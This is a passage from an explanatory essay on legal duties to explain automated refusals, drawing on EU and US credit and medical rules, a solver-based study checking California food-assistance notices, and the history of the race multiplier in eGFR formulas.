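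BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to the AI Act. This would rule out such summaries. BEUC also wants official guidelines to set up a process in which a person first asks for an explanation, then complains to a regulator if the answer suggests a breach. BEUC is a lobby group, and the guidelines may not adopt its recommendations.

### US duties to explain

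US law has no general right of this kind, but it has long had one for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling applicants that they didn't reach the required score is not specific enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and doesn't let the lender leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

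A lender can work out its reasons after the decision, for example by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who passed. That calculation uses the real score. A surrogate rule that named the wrong factor would break the requirement, and so would the phi-2 credit summary that left out the loan amount, by far the largest influence on the prediction. The duty is narrower than the patient's list, though, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the outcome.

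In medicine, the comparable US rule protects the clinician's judgement and gives the patient no right to an explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026.

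This test is closer to verifiability than to faithfulness, since a doctor can check a reason even if a language model found it after the recommendation was made. But the condition is about the basis for the software's own recommendation, and Hospital B's kidney rule would give the doctor a different basis to review. So a fitted summary might help the doctor reach the right decision and still not meet the condition.

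### A lawful reason and the actual cause

These laws differ partly because a refusal can have a lawful reason that didn't cause it. A *lawful reason* is one that the applicable rule permits and the facts support. At Hospital B, the 74-year-old woman's eGFR of 38 is a lawful reason to refuse her, but the network probably refused her because of her age.

The protocol excludes her anyway, so the difference matters to her only if her kidneys recover and she reapplies. The same network also rejects the 75-year-old with an eGFR of 60, although he has not failed any condition. An honest letter to him would give his age as the reason, which would give him strong grounds for an appeal. The hospital therefore has an incentive to send letters that cite kidney function whenever a patient's results allow it, and the patients who receive them will never learn that age counted.

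Checking whether a stated reason is lawful only requires comparing it with the rule, whereas finding the cause of the decision requires access to the system.

### Checking food-assistance notices against the law

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla automate the check for lawfulness. They studied CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, in which counties must send people a notice explaining each decision. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translated the programme's regulations into logical rules, each stored with its citation, and then translated the county's explanation using the same vocabulary. A solver checked whether the rules, the explanation, the facts and the outcome were logically consistent. The method doesn't use any information about how the decision was made, so it works for decisions by a person, a rule or a neural network, but it can't show that the stated reason caused the decision.

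The researchers took 50 cases from the state's public registry of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They didn't have the original case files, so they reconstructed the explanations and facts from the written decisions.

One case concerned a man who lived alone in San Diego County. In June 2020 the county told him that his benefits would end because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, and the study used a limit of $2,082:

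**728.11 + 1,950.30 = 2,678.41 > 2,082**

The relevant rule was:

**GrossIncome > Limit → ¬Eligible**

The solver returned "sat", meaning the explanation was consistent with the law. The researchers then changed the outcome to "eligible" without changing the explanation. This time the solver returned "unsat", and its unsatisfiable core, the set of conflicting conditions, identified the regulation behind the notice.

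They did this for all 50 cases, which gave 100 tests:

| Category | Accuracy at telling consistent from inconsistent | F1 for identifying the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The reported overall accuracy is 0.977, although the rows average 0.98.

According to Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, the cores consistently included the expected regulation, so the lower F1 scores must come mostly from extra ones. If a core always includes the right regulation, the score depends only on P, the share of the named regulations that were right:

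**F1 = 2P ÷ (1 + P)**

For income, the score of 0.51 then corresponds to a P of about 0.34, meaning roughly one in three of the named regulations is right. For citizenship, about seven in ten are right. Even the income result could save a lawyer time, since checking three regulations is much quicker than searching the whole manual.

The encoded rules may explain some of the errors. The paper's examples include the gross-income rule twice, with different citations, and a minimal core needs only one of them. Another example encodes the requirement that students must have an exemption to be eligible:

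**Student → HasExemption**

This formula states that every student has an exemption and doesn't mention eligibility. A student without an exemption therefore contradicts it whatever the county decides, so the solver would flag a correct refusal as an error. That might have contributed to the lower accuracy on student cases, though the paper doesn't trace those errors.

### Why reversed outcomes make an easy test

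Reversing the outcome produces an obvious mistake. The San Diego notice would in effect tell the man that he was eligible *because* his income was too high, which any caseworker would notice without a solver. The researchers also tested only cases that rested on a single regulation, so that each reversal could be traced to one regulation.

A real faulty notice is more likely to give a plausible reason for a refusal. The county might use last year's limit, miscount the household or overlook an exception. The test included no deliberate errors of this kind. The violations it detected came from the researchers' reversals, so the results don't show how many unlawful explanations the counties had sent. The registry also records how the judges ruled, so a harder test could check whether the system flags the notices behind decisions that judges overturned.

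The San Diego hearing shows what a consistency check can miss. The man testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income, and that the benefits might end that month. He didn't dispute the amounts. Without the benefits, his income would have been $728.11, far below the limit. The judge relied on a separate regulation that counts unemployment compensation as income, and upheld the county's decision. In the study, the solver received the total income as a fact, so the check didn't examine whether his benefits should be included.

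Suppose the judge had agreed with him. Using only the income rule above, the solver would give these results:

| Countable income | Outcome "not eligible" | Outcome "eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| $2,678.41 | sat | unsat |
| $728.11 | sat | sat |

With the lower income, the refusal is still "consistent" because the rule covers only people above the limit. The solver would catch the mistake if someone also entered the county's claim that his income exceeded the limit, which would contradict the $728.11. Another remedy is to run the reversal on real notices. If "eligible" is also consistent, the stated reason doesn't justify the refusal. The researchers used reversal to create test cases, but it may be more useful as part of the check.

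A refusal that follows from the rule and the facts can still be wrong if the facts are wrong. The county forecast the $728.11 by assuming that the man would work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, then multiplying two weeks' pay by 2.167 to get a monthly figure. If his hours had fallen, the calculation would still have been consistent, but the result would have been too high.

The sentence that the study analysed from the notice gives the reason for the decision but not the amounts, the forecast or the fact that unemployment benefits counted. The man asked for a hearing six days after the notice and kept his benefits while he waited, knowing that he might have to repay them. With the missing details and a citation to the regulation on unemployment compensation, he could have judged his chances before taking that risk. BEUC cites another EU ruling, under which people should know enough to decide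 whether going to court is worthwhile.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A system can apply and explain a rule correctly even when the rule is bad. Suppose the trial's sponsor copied the eGFR limit of 45 from an earlier trial of a drug cleared by the kidneys, but the new drug is cleared by the liver. The patient's summary would be faithful, complete and properly cited, but the refusal would have no medical purpose. The explanation could even make things worse, because people who receive one may be less inclined to appeal, as in the Dublin study of imagined court rulings.

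This has happened with eGFR itself. A formula published in 2009 and widely used in US laboratories multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got a higher one:

**18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9**

The derivation "eGFR 20.9, limit 20, not yet eligible" was valid, and a summary could have cited a real laboratory report for it. But the patient still waited longer than someone of another race with the same age, sex and blood test result.

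Defenders of explicit rules can reply that anyone could read the multiplier. Critics could calculate whom it affected and by how much, which would have been far harder if a neural network had learned a similar adjustment from past decisions. A new formula without race appeared in 2021, and in 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had held back. A hospital can similarly test a trial rule by lowering the limit from 45 to 30 and counting how many past applicants would have qualified. The police data-sharing system built by Bouche-Pillon and colleagues also supports corrections by recording when two encoded rules give contradictory answers, so that an expert can repair the rules.

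The reply is weaker if the contested judgement lies inside a vague predicate such as "severe", which the formula doesn't break down further. It also depends on someone with the power to change the rule being willing to listen. An individual appeal usually settles only whether officials applied the rule correctly. The judge in San Diego applied an income limit based on federal standards, and the man could not have changed it at that hearing however well he understood it. A letter could help by naming who set the rule and who can amend it. For a trial, that would usually be the sponsor, with the approval of an ethics committee. Even then, change can be slow. The 2009 formula's multiplier was public for 12 years before its replacement appeared.
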